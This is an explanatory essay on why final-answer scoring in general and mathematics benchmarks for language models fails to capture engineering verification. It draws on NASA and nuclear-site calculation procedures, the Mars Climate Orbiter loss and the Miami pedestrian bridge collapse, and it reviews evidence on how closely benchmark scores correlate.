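# What general instruction and mathematics benchmarks miss about engineering reasoning and verification

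## What a benchmark score is, and what engineers mean by verification

Companies now use large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text, for engineering work such as sizing a pipe, checking a beam or writing the code that controls a pump. To decide which model to trust with this work, people usually rely on benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's replies. The best-known ones test general knowledge, instruction following or mathematics. Engineers have long checked calculations before anyone builds from them, a practice they call verification. People disagree about whether a high score on the general and mathematical benchmarks is evidence that a model can do that kind of checking.

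### The parts of a benchmark

Every benchmark starts from tasks. Take a simple one: a beam 6 metres long rests on a support at each end and carries a load of 10 kilonewtons on every metre of its length. What is the largest bending moment in the beam? The textbook formula is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the length, so the answer is 10 × 36 / 8 = 45 kilonewton-metres. That number goes into the answer key, the set of reference answers. A grader compares each reply with the key and gives it a mark. Then somebody takes the average. If sᵢ is the mark on task i and there are N tasks, the published score is

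S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

and this one number is what a buyer sees in a table of models.

The cheapest grading method is exact match. A short program extracts the last stated result from the reply, compares it with the key (usually with some allowance for rounding) and gives a 1 or a 0. Comparing only the last stated result is called final-answer scoring. Multiple-choice tests work the same way, with letters in place of numbers. Nobody has to read the working, so marking thousands of replies costs almost nothing, and two people who run the same program get the same score. However, a model that reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same point as a model that reasoned properly.

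An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's reply, usually using a rubric, a written list of criteria that are often weighted. For the beam, a rubric might give two points for the right formula, one for carrying the units through, and one for comparing the moment with what the beam can bear. The score is the points earned divided by the points available, so a reply with the right number but no comparison gets 3/4. A rubric can therefore give credit for working that exact match ignores, if the judge reads the working correctly, which is a separate question.

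The remaining kind of grader runs the model's output. It executes a program against a set of tests or puts a proposed design into a simulator. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that software engineers use: the model receives a real reported fault, writes a patch, and succeeds if the patch resolves the fault. Two very different patches can both pass. Naser and colleagues call this method rigorous, but doubt that it carries over to the rest of engineering, where a single pass/fail test suite often does not capture what makes an answer correct.

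Averaging can also hide a consistent failure. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks contain a limit that the answer must respect. A model that ignores the limit every time but gets everything else right scores 95 per cent. Naser and colleagues criticize benchmarks that pool mixed questions for this problem more generally, and they built theirs to avoid it. They divided engineering into 55 subdomains, crossed those with seven types of task (calculation, design, troubleshooting and so on) and three levels of difficulty, and put 50 questions in each of the 1,155 resulting cells. A user can then see where a model fails by checking its scores in individual cells.

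For any grader to work, somebody has to know beforehand what counts as a right answer. Someone solved the beam problem before the model saw it, or wrote the tests that the patch has to pass. An engineer designing a new beam has no answer key, and relies on verification to establish trust in the calculated numbers.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. In NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, a section of its systems engineering handbook, verification means proof that a product complies with its requirements, each of which is a written statement of something the product "shall" do. Validation means showing that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. Both can be done by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration, but engineers verify a product against the approved requirements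 and validate it against the concept of operations, a document that describes how people will use the product. They do validation testing under realistic or simulated conditions. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm summarized the difference in two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: "am I building the right product?" for validation, and "am I building the product right?" for verification.

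Suppose the beam can bear a moment of 40 kilonewton-metres and is required to carry the stated load, which produces a moment of 45. The beam fails verification, even though 45 is the correct answer to the exam question. A beam that can bear 60 passes. But if the owner intends to park a lorry on it, the stated load was wrong, and the beam will fail validation despite having passed verification.

People who simulate physical systems use "verification" and "validation" in a related sense. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, while validation compares its results with measurements to see whether the equations describe the real system well enough for the intended use. A program that correctly solves the equations for a rigid support can pass verification but fail validation because the real support is soft clay.

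Here, engineering verification means checking that a calculation or design meets its stated requirements and contains no errors of execution. Naser and colleagues apply the idea to language models as verification behaviour, which includes detecting missing inputs and reasoning without silently breaking a constraint. In a slightly broader sense, the term covers whatever a model does to test premises, units, limits and results, and whether it acts on what it finds. A model that notices a negative absolute temperature but continues anyway has only partly verified its work.

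### What a reviewable calculation contains

Nuclear sites are a useful source for the rules of engineering paperwork because their procedures are explicit. Savannah River Site's *Engineering Calculations* (2007), from a US government nuclear complex in South Carolina, treats a calculation as a written record of the reasoning that supports a design or an engineering decision. Staff must complete, check, review and approve the record before anyone uses the result. The middle column below follows that procedure, and the right-hand column gives the practical reason for each part.

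| Part | What the record holds | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every input, numbered, with its source | Look up the source and see whether the value fits this case |
| Assumptions | Every assumption, numbered, with a justification | Reject one and find which results fall with it |
| Method | The steps in order, the origin of unusual equations, the computer codes used | Repeat the work, or reach the result another way |
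| Units | The units in the numerical working | Catch a mismatch |
| Result | What the calculation produced | Compare it with a rough estimate |
| Limit check | A plain statement that the result does or does not meet the objective | Tell at once whether the design is acceptable |
| Sign-off | Dated signatures of the originator and the checker | Know who vouches for the work |

The procedure includes a sample conclusion for a calculation that finds a structure can withstand a wind of 117 miles per hour. The required design wind is 178 miles per hour, so the conclusion must state that the structure does not meet the requirement. If the same problem appeared on a benchmark that scores only the final answer, and the question was "what wind can the structure withstand?", a reply of 117 would earn full marks without comparing it to the required wind.

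The record also has a place for unknowns. A preliminary calculation must list its open items and why each is open, for example because the supplier has not confirmed a figure. A confirmed calculation may not have any open items. An engineer who lacks an input is therefore not supposed to fill the gap with a plausible number.

Engineers document their work so that a stranger can check it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's procedure *Design Analysis and Calculations* (1999) requires enough detail for a technically qualified person to verify the results "without recourse to the originator". A record fails this requirement if the checker has to ask the designer where a number came from. An auditable artifact is a deliverable, such as a calculation file, drawing or computer model, whose inputs, assumptions, steps and checks a reviewer can trace without the designer's help.

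Not every calculation needs a full record. Savannah River exempts day-to-day support work, such as finding the weight of a component before moving it. Oak Ridge varies the amount of analysis and documentation according to factors including the hazard, the importance to safety and the economic impact. For routine work, an engineer may want only a quick estimate from a chat reply, with no supporting documentation. A full record is needed when other people will rely on the number to build, buy or operate something.

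### Checking by a second engineer

Designers tend to miss their own mistakes when they reread their work, so the rules require someone else to check it. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, requires the checkers to be people who did not produce the design, although they may work for the same organisation. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Design Verification* (2002) also requires checkers to be skilled enough to have done the original work themselves.

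That procedure lets the checker review the design documents in detail, make an alternate calculation, or test a prototype. The alternate calculation may well be cruder than the original. A hand calculation can check a computer analysis, for example, because it only has to be accurate enough to catch a gross error. The checker can also run the problem through different software. The procedure has an attached list of 24 questions, most of which have little to do with arithmetic. Some cover whether the designer selected the right inputs, whether the assumptions are reasonable, and whether other disciplines have confirmed the information they supplied. Another is "Is the output reasonable compared to input?"

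The word "checked" on a drawing can mean very different amounts of work, regardless of who did the check. The Institution of Structural Engineers, a British professional body, has a form on which the checker declares how deep the check went. The form, *Calculation model design and check certificate*, distinguishes a review of the overall process, spot checks on critical areas, a basic check for failures that could bring the structure down, and a full check of every element.

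Two official investigations, one into a lost spacecraft and one into a collapsed bridge, show such checks failing in practice. They cannot be used to estimate an error rate, since these projects were investigated because they had failed. Neither report counts the designs in which a checker caught a similar mistake in time, or in which the mistake did no harm.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999, as it arrived at Mars. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a computer file that gave values in the wrong units. The spacecraft steadied itself with spinning wheels, which gradually built up momentum, and it occasionally fired small thrusters to remove that momentum. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. Software on the ground calculated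 the impulse (force multiplied by time) of each firing and wrote it to the file, which navigators used to model the trajectory. The specification called for impulse in newton-seconds, the metric unit, but the software wrote it in pound-seconds.

One pound of force is 4.45 newtons. When the file held the number 1, the actual push was 4.45 newton-seconds, but the navigation software counted it as 1 newton-second. The number was correct in pound-seconds, so anyone who knew the unit could have interpreted it properly. Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, because sunlight pushed unevenly on the spacecraft's lopsided solar panel. The errors accumulated over nine months.

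The spacecraft was supposed to pass 226 kilometres above the planet at its closest approach. In the last week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before the engine burn it fell to 110. The spacecraft could survive a pass as low as 80 kilometres. When the navigators recalculated the altitude afterwards with the correct unit, they got 57 kilometres.

The case is useful because there were many chances to catch the error. Almost as soon as the navigators began using the files, in April 1999, they could see that something in them was wrong. Position estimates that used only the Doppler shift of the radio signal kept putting the flight path closer to the planet than the other methods did. But the Doppler shift measures speed along the line between Earth and the spacecraft, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line, so the navigators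 could not see the full size of the problem. The team raised its doubts by email instead of through the formal procedure for reporting anomalies, and nobody resolved them. The spacecraft's computer was also making the same calculation in the correct unit and sending the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. Those results were in effect an alternate calculation, and the board thought that comparing them with the tracking data early on might have exposed the mistake.

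In Boehm's terms, this was a failure to build the product right. The written requirement was sensible, but the output did not comply with it. It seems that no one tested the ground software from end to end against the specification, either. Edward Stone, director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, focused on "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error" in JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*.

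### The Florida International University bridge

On 15 March 2018 a pedestrian bridge under construction in Miami fell onto the road beneath it, killing six people and injuring ten. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, identified errors in the design calculations as the probable cause. Structural design compares the demand on a part, which is the force it must resist, with its capacity, which is the force it can resist. NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) describes errors in both. Engineers deliberately overstate the demand and understate the capacity, then require the capacity to be larger, which leaves a safety margin.

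The bridge was a concrete truss: a deck and a canopy, with a single row of upright and slanting members between them. Near the north end a slanting member pushed down and outwards on the deck. Friction and a few steel bars were supposed to keep it from sliding off. With the values that the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, chose for friction and the other constants, the bridge code's formula for the capacity of that joint reduces to

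capacity = 0.9 × (A × f + P)

where A is the area of steel crossing the joint, f is the strength of the steel and P is the permanent force that squeezes the joint together.

FIGG multiplied the weight of the bridge by 1.25 when it calculated P. That factor is meant to overstate a structure's weight, which is cautious when weight is the load. In this formula, however, weight adds strength by pressing the joint together, so overstating it made the joint look stronger than it was. The Federal Highway Administration, which rechecked the design for the investigators, recommends a factor of 0.9 here and considers 1.0 the highest justifiable value. FIGG also included passing loads, such as pedestrians, in a term that the code reserves for permanent ones. The capacity it calculated was about 20 per cent too high.

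The error in the demand was larger. FIGG had four computer models of the bridge. It took its design figures from two that gave less than 1,000 kips at the joint (a kip is a thousand pounds of force). Another model gave 2,000 kips. After the collapse, four engineers at the highway administration each modelled the span in different software and got between 1,806 and 1,846 kips. The NTSB could not establish why FIGG had not used its own higher figure. The joint ended up with 4.8 square inches of steel across it, and by the highway administration's check it needed another 13 square inches.

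None of this was obvious. The formula came from the right code, the units were consistent, and licensed engineers at FIGG had signed and checked the calculations. Florida also required a review by a separate firm, which its manual defines as an "independent verification of the design using different programs and independent processes". The firm, Louis Berger, first bid $110,000, then agreed to do the work for $61,000 and in seven weeks instead of ten. Its engineer used different software, but he modelled only the finished bridge and did not check the construction stages or the joints. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the budget and time for it were never agreed. Louis Berger still signed and sealed a certification that it had verified the plans and that they met the requirements. It did not hold the state's qualification for bridges of this type,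 although the state's website mistakenly listed it as qualified. The review met most of the requirements for independence, since it used a different engineer, company and program, but it missed the problem at the joint because it did not analyse the joints.

The concrete began to crack on 24 February, when the span first carried its own weight, and the cracks eventually grew to more than 40 times the width that engineers often accept in reinforced concrete. They were physical evidence against the calculation and called for validation, which means comparing the model with the world. FIGG told the other parties several times that there was no safety concern. On the day of the collapse, a crew retightened the steel rods inside the slanting member to deal with the cracks. The member lay at about 32 degrees to the deck, so tightening it pushed the joint sideways with roughly 1.6 times the clamping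 force it added. The bridge fell just after the crew finished.

Afterwards the highway administration could not determine with certainty where the low demand figure had come from. FIGG's calculations were most detailed for the completed bridge and least detailed for the stage at which the span fell, so the investigators had to build their own models to learn what load the joint had been carrying. The file was not reviewable by Oak Ridge's standard, because a qualified outsider could not verify it without going back to FIGG.

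## What the scoring rules can and cannot register

Every benchmark marks only part of each reply, such as the last number, against an answer key. Two replies to the same question that match in that part get the same mark, however much they differ elsewhere. The score therefore cannot directly reflect anything else the model does. This is the simplest reason to doubt that general and mathematical benchmarks measure engineering verification.

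Behaviour that is not scored directly can still affect the score. A model that gets 80 per cent of its answers right at the first attempt, then rechecks its work and fixes half of the errors, scores 90. But a model that never rechecks and makes fewer slips can also score 90, and a buyer who sees only the scores cannot tell the two apart. Writing down an assumption, naming the source of an input or comparing a stress with its limit does not change the calculated stress, so these steps have no effect on a score based only on that value.

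### What earns a point

MMLU is probably the best-known test of general knowledge. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) assembled 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students had gathered from free online sources such as practice exams. In the original procedure, the model reads a question, four options and the word "Answer:". The software then takes as the reply whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, so the model writes no working. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this format because free text is hard to grade and had no standard measure. The loss of detail carries over to later research. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses the replies of 4,272 models to 13,232 MMLU questions, but its data record only whether each reply was right or wrong.

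IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), tests whether a model follows instructions. Its 541 prompts are built around 25 types of instruction that a simple program can check, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas. One prompt is about who built the first artificial ice rink and limits the reply to fewer than 487 words. The program counts the words, so a reply that named the wrong person would pass if it were short enough. Zhou and colleagues also removed illogical prompts, since randomly combined instructions can conflict (for example, five paragraphs in under 20 words). That is reasonable for a test of instruction following, but finding out that two requirements conflict is a normal part of an engineer's job.

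*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, ten in each of eight categories. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. An LLM judge rates each reply from 1 to 10, and its instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge could mark down a reply for accuracy if it ignored a physical limit, but the instructions don't tell it to check physical limits. The aim was to predict which replies people would prefer. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

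Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it the answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. On a question about the total cost of some books, it approved an answer of $295, although it got the correct total, $280, when asked to solve the problem itself. Giving it a reference solution reduced the failures to 3 in 20. Current judges are far better at arithmetic than GPT-4 was in 2023, but the result still suggests that a judge grades better when somebody has already worked out what to look for.

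The older mathematics benchmarks score only the final answer. GSM8K consists of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) counted a problem as solved if the final answer was right. They also trained separate models, called verifiers, to estimate whether a solution was correct. They labeled the training solutions by final answer alone and acknowledged that some labeled "correct" would contain flawed reasoning. The verifiers learned to predict whether a final answer matched the answer key, which is much narrower than what engineers mean by verification.

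*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduces a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The model puts its final answer in a box, and a program standardizes the answer's format, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same, and compares it with the key. The model may include units or leave them out, which does no harm in a mathematics competition because the question usually fixes the unit. However, the file that led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter was wrong only in its units.

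*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) evaluates Minerva, a model trained for quantitative problems. It counts a solution as correct if the final answer matches the key, "independent of the quality of the chain-of-thought preceding it". Chain of thought is the working that a model writes before its answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work that found models often reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning, though it describes the research on this as preliminary.

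The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, the most demanding of these benchmarks, from unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, explain that the answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a model has less than a 1 per cent chance of guessing one. A correct answer is therefore much better evidence of real mathematical work than a correct letter on MMLU, but the score still depends only on the answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and gets 1 point if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The prompt includes instructions to explain the reasoning and to "verify your answer satisfies all problem requirements", but neither earns a point by itself.

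FrontierMath also gives 0 to a model that submits nothing. If a model's estimated probability of being right is p, answering has an expected score of p and withholding an answer scores 0, so the model should always answer, even when p is tiny. The same holds for any test that scores wrong and withheld answers the same. The Savannah River procedure instead requires an engineer to declare a missing input as an open item.

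### A beam that is strong enough and still unacceptable

A steel beam 8 metres long rests on a support at each end and carries 10 kilonewtons per metre, including its own weight. The steel has a stiffness E of 210 gigapascals. The cross-section has a second moment of area I of 10,000 cm⁴, which measures how well its shape resists bending, and a section modulus of 500 cm³, which converts a bending moment into a stress. The stress may not exceed 165 megapascals, and the beam may not sag more than 1/360 of its span under the full load.

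Moment = wL²/8 = 10 × 8² / 8 = 80 kilonewton-metres

Stress = moment / section modulus = 80,000,000 / 500,000 = 160 megapascals

Deflection = 5wL⁴ / (384EI) = 5 × 10 × 8,000⁴ / (384 × 210,000 × 100,000,000) = 25.4 millimetres

The last two lines use newtons and millimetres. The stress is below its limit of 165 N/mm², but the deflection exceeds its limit of 8,000 / 360 = 22.2 millimetres by 14 per cent. To pass, the beam would need a second moment of area of about 11,430 cm⁴. The beam would not break, but it might crack the plaster beneath it or make the floor feel springy, and an engineer could not approve it against the stated requirements.

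Suppose a benchmark question gives all these data and asks for the largest bending moment. One model replies "80". Another replies "80, but the beam sags too much and you need a bigger section". A third replies "80, so the beam is fine". Final-answer scoring gives all three full marks, although the third reply could lead somebody to install the wrong beam. None of the benchmarks above contains this question, so this result is inferred from their scoring rules.

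| Rule as in | What earns the mark | Mark for "80, so the beam is fine" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | The letter next to 80 | Full |
| IFEval | The requested length, format or keywords | Full if the format is right, even if the moment is wrong |
| MT-Bench | A judge's rating out of 10 | Depends on whether the judge works out the deflection |
| GSM8K and MATH | 80 as the final answer | Full |
| FrontierMath | A function that returns 80 | Full |

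Exact match could reward a model for checking the deflection if the question were different. A benchmark could use the same data to ask "Does this beam meet its requirements?", with a key of "no", or to ask for the smallest second moment of area that satisfies both limits. The fault therefore lies less in exact match than in the questions people have used it to score. But a model can guess a yes-or-no answer correctly half the time, and a question about requirements is also a hint that there is something to check. Real work often comes without that hint. The independent review of the Miami bridge, for example, covered only the parts in its scope, which did not include the joints.

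### Construct validity

Naser and colleagues make the same case about mathematics benchmarks in general. They accept that these benchmarks are a serious test of whether a model can carry out long derivations and manipulate symbols without error. But the benchmarks measure correctness in an abstract setting where physical constraints and feasibility checks "are not central scoring objects". A feasibility check tests whether a proposed state or design can exist within physical and stated limits, as the deflection comparison does for the beam. They make a related complaint about instruction following, where a model can learn to be helpful and cooperative in conversation while failing to point out a missing input, check dimensions or state an assumption. They argue that many evaluations confuse "produced an answer" with "produced a usable artifact".

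The scoring rules show that these benchmarks leave such checks out. Naser and colleagues also claim that a benchmark without them tends to overestimate how ready a model is for use. That claim is empirical, and the scoring rules alone cannot settle it. It would be wrong if the models with the best mathematics scores were also the ones that check limits and question their inputs.

Psychologists have long dealt with this problem because they cannot observe personality traits directly. They call the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure its construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. The kinds of evidence it discusses include content validity, which is whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of the ability, and predictive validity, which includes how well a score forecasts later performance.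 The argument from content challenges only content validity. A vocabulary test with no questions about law might still predict success at law school quite well.

Validity also depends on what people claim a test measures. In a worked example, Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of how well models answer grade-school mathematics questions, but they want more clarity when people extend the result to "logical reasoning". A buyer who uses the same score to choose a model for structural design stretches it much further, and it would be unfair to blame the makers of GSM8K for that.

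Bean and colleagues also examined how often benchmark makers consider validity at all. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out articles that did not fit, leaving 522. Finally, 29 experts reviewed those by hand and kept 445 benchmarks. For each one, they recorded what it was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers drew from the results.

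Of the 445 benchmarks, 81.3 per cent scored answers at least partly by exact match, and 40.7 per cent used no other method. LLM judges appeared in 17.1 per cent and human ratings in 13.0 per cent. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest often could not tell whether one model's lead over another was more than luck. Evidence for construct validity was presented by 53.4 per cent.

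The review leaves out benchmarks that companies or institutes publish outside the conferences, and anything newer than 2024. Two reviewers who independently coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Results for the more subjective categories, such as whether a paper gives evidence of validity, could change with different reviewers. Whether a benchmark uses exact match is much easier to establish, and that is the figure that matters most here.

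A test's origin can limit what its scores mean. Students take AIME, a mathematics competition, without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME problems is therefore weak evidence of how it handles awkward numbers. Textbook engineering problems have a similar bias, since the author has usually supplied every value the student needs and nothing that contradicts those values.

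### The step before the mathematics

There is some direct evidence that mathematics tests usually skip a separate skill, turning a description of a physical situation into equations. In *EngiBench*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) took engineering problems with definite answers and rewrote each in several ways. One version changed the numbers and wording. Another added the formulas, constants and definitions needed to solve the problem. A third removed the engineering context and left a purely mathematical problem with the same structure. Most of the 16 models tested did best on the mathematical version, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in setting up the equations.

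How much this matters depends heavily on the model. On the multi-step problems, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, lost 11.4 per cent when the numbers and wording changed, gained 16.6 per cent with the added knowledge, and gained another 15.5 per cent when only the mathematics was left. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, the loss was 1.2 per cent and the two gains were 2.4 and 2.5 per cent. So having to translate the engineering problems into mathematics lowered the stronger model's score very little. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably lose even less on problems of this type. But these problems have complete data and unique answers, so they do not test whether a model can detect a faulty question.

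### Formal proofs and software tests

A mathematician might object that mathematics has much better verification than engineering does. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Coq, the author writes a proof in a formal language, and a program rejects it unless every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A reader has to trust this fairly small checking program and read the statement of the theorem carefully, but doesn't have to trust the author or even understand the argument. Oak Ridge wants a calculation that a qualified stranger can verify without going back to its author, and a formal proof meets that standard better than almost any engineering file.

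The popular mathematics scores do not come from formal proofs. Although formal benchmarks already existed, Hendrycks and colleagues designed MATH around ordinary mathematical language and boxed answers, partly because translating advanced mathematics into a formal language by hand takes so long. A high MATH score therefore cannot be audited the way a formal proof can.

The larger difficulty is that a proof establishes what follows from its premises, while an engineer also has to find out whether the premises describe the structure. Many building codes apply a limit of span/360 only to the imposed load, such as people and furniture, and leave out the permanent weight. If 2 of the beam's 10 kilonewtons per metre are permanent, the other 8 bend it by 20.3 millimetres, and it passes. If the builder instead fixes the ends rigidly into massive walls, so that they cannot rotate, the deflection under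 the full load drops to a fifth of its earlier value, about 5 millimetres. A proof assistant would accept a correct derivation of any of these results, but somebody has to read the code and look at the drawings to know which one applies.

A proof assistant would not have caught the error in the Miami bridge design. It would have confirmed that the joint's capacity followed from the permanent force FIGG put into the formula, even though that force was overstated. The orbiter is a better case for formal methods, because a program that tracked units could have rejected the faulty file. In NASA's terms, formal methods are very good at verification and much weaker at validation.

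Some mathematics benchmarks test checking as well as final answers. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests whether a model can find the mistakes, step by step, in solutions to recent olympiad problems. Strong models wrote the solutions and the mistakes were not planted, so they can be subtle. The entire solution must be correct for full points. This is a real test of verification, but it covers errors in the reasoning more than errors in the problem, since olympiad organisers take care that their problems make sense.

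Software tests are a stronger counterexample. A test runs the model's program and can check anything that somebody knows how to compute. If a model writes a function that selects a beam, one line of test code can calculate the deflection and compare it with the limit. The function that picks the 10,000 cm⁴ section fails, however the model explained its choice. The scoring rule includes the deflection limit, so the argument from content does not apply.

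Such tests can work even when nobody has solved the problem. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of problems that were unsolved when Epoch AI selected them, each with its own checking program. Most new results in mathematics are written proofs that are hard to check, but some problems ask for an object with exactly specified properties. A computer can easily confirm those properties even if it could never find the object by trying every possibility. Much of engineering design has the same form. Finding a bridge layout that meets forty requirements can take weeks, while checking a proposed one can take minutes if somebody has put all forty into a form a computer can evaluate.

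A test suite checks only the limits that someone wrote into it. If a beam test checks only stress, a beam that violates another limit will still pass. Executable scoring can therefore show a buyer that a design met the written limits, but it gives no credit for noticing a missing one. The suite would also pass a program that chose the right section by luck or relied on an undeclared assumption about the supports, because running the program does not give a reviewer a record of how the section was chosen.

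### Mathematics scores in late 2026

The best models now have little room left to improve on the well-known mathematics benchmarks. When MATH came out in 2021, models scored between 3.0 and 6.9 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that, on existing trends, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40 per cent, which they called impractical, and they thought new algorithms would be necessary. In November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that top models scored above 90 per cent on both GSM8K and MATH, but that none solved more than 2 per cent of FrontierMath.

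FrontierMath became saturated in less than two years. The best models now score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. Early in 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, or 31 per cent, up from a previous high of 19 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. In June, Claude Fable 5 reached 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 per cent for that model. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, so the model missed one. If another model missed two, a buyer choosing between them would learn almost nothing about which is better, even at mathematics.

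Part of the rise comes from a change to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. In 2024, second reviews of a random sample had found errors in only about 1 problem in 20. When the answer key is wrong, final-answer scoring gives a model zero for a correct answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records, for example, that several models had correctly solved one public problem as written, but the problem statement contained a mistake. Scores from before and after June are therefore not strictly comparable. The correction does not explain the whole rise, since GPT-5.5 scored about 75 per cent on the new Tier 4 and GPT-6 Astra scored 98.

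AI mathematics has also moved beyond tests with an answer key. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems by the time it came out, and the company released two more results, on the gaps between prime numbers, along with the model. In 2026 Scientific American described a project that collected problems from mathematicians in many fields and paid experts to grade the proofs that AI systems wrote. The graders spent two days at Harvard reading the proofs. They accepted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, which is roughly a journal's standard for accepting a paper with minor revisions. One of the mathematicians involved called the grading "a painful, thankless task". Because the graders read the whole argument, their work is much closer to an engineer's design review than exact-match scoring is.

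The argument from content supports only limited conclusions, because a scoring rule that leaves out an ability gives no evidence that the model lacks it. It would be very surprising if a model that can write a research-level proof could not calculate a beam's deflection and compare it with 22.2 millimetres. There is also evidence that models can find errors that experts have missed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that the corrections to FrontierMath began with an AI-assisted review, which flagged about a third of the problems for fatal errors. Expert mathematicians had written and reviewed those problems, and Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid even before its human reviewers had finished. But that review was set up to find errors, whereas the beam question asks only for the moment. A model can score 100 per cent on questions like it whether or not it mentions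 the deflection.

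## Whether general and mathematics scores predict engineering scores

A mathematics benchmark may predict abilities it doesn't test, just as a vocabulary test might predict success at law school. If the models with the best mathematics scores are also the best at sizing beams and catching bad inputs, a buyer can choose by mathematics scores alone. A lot of data supports this argument, which is the best one against the claim that such scores are a poor guide to engineering ability.

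### How closely benchmark scores agree

Epoch AI measured how similarly 15 benchmarks rank the same models, choosing the benchmarks so that every pair had at least five models in common. It used the rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for two in different categories, such as a mathematics test and a coding test. Epoch AI found that models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at coding and reasoning too.

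Even mathematics tests do not always rank models in the same order. *Benchmark^2* (2026) compares them using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It reports a tau of 0.99 between two olympiad-level tests, but only 0.65 between AIME 2024 and MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.65 means that the two tests rank about one pair in six in opposite orders. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so chance probably explains some of the difference.

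Statisticians can summarize a table of correlations with a general factor, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variance (how much the models' scores differ). Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 per cent in a different dataset, although its analysis supports up to three factors. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90 per cent for 19 models on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, a programming test and a science test. By comparison, the general factor in human intelligence tests typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent.

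Older studies mostly have similar results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis of just 29 models that needed three factors, and another in which a general factor explained 65.6 per cent of the variance. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also finds a single general factor, but some questions on the same subject, including mathematics questions from different benchmarks, were more closely correlated than that factor alone would predict.

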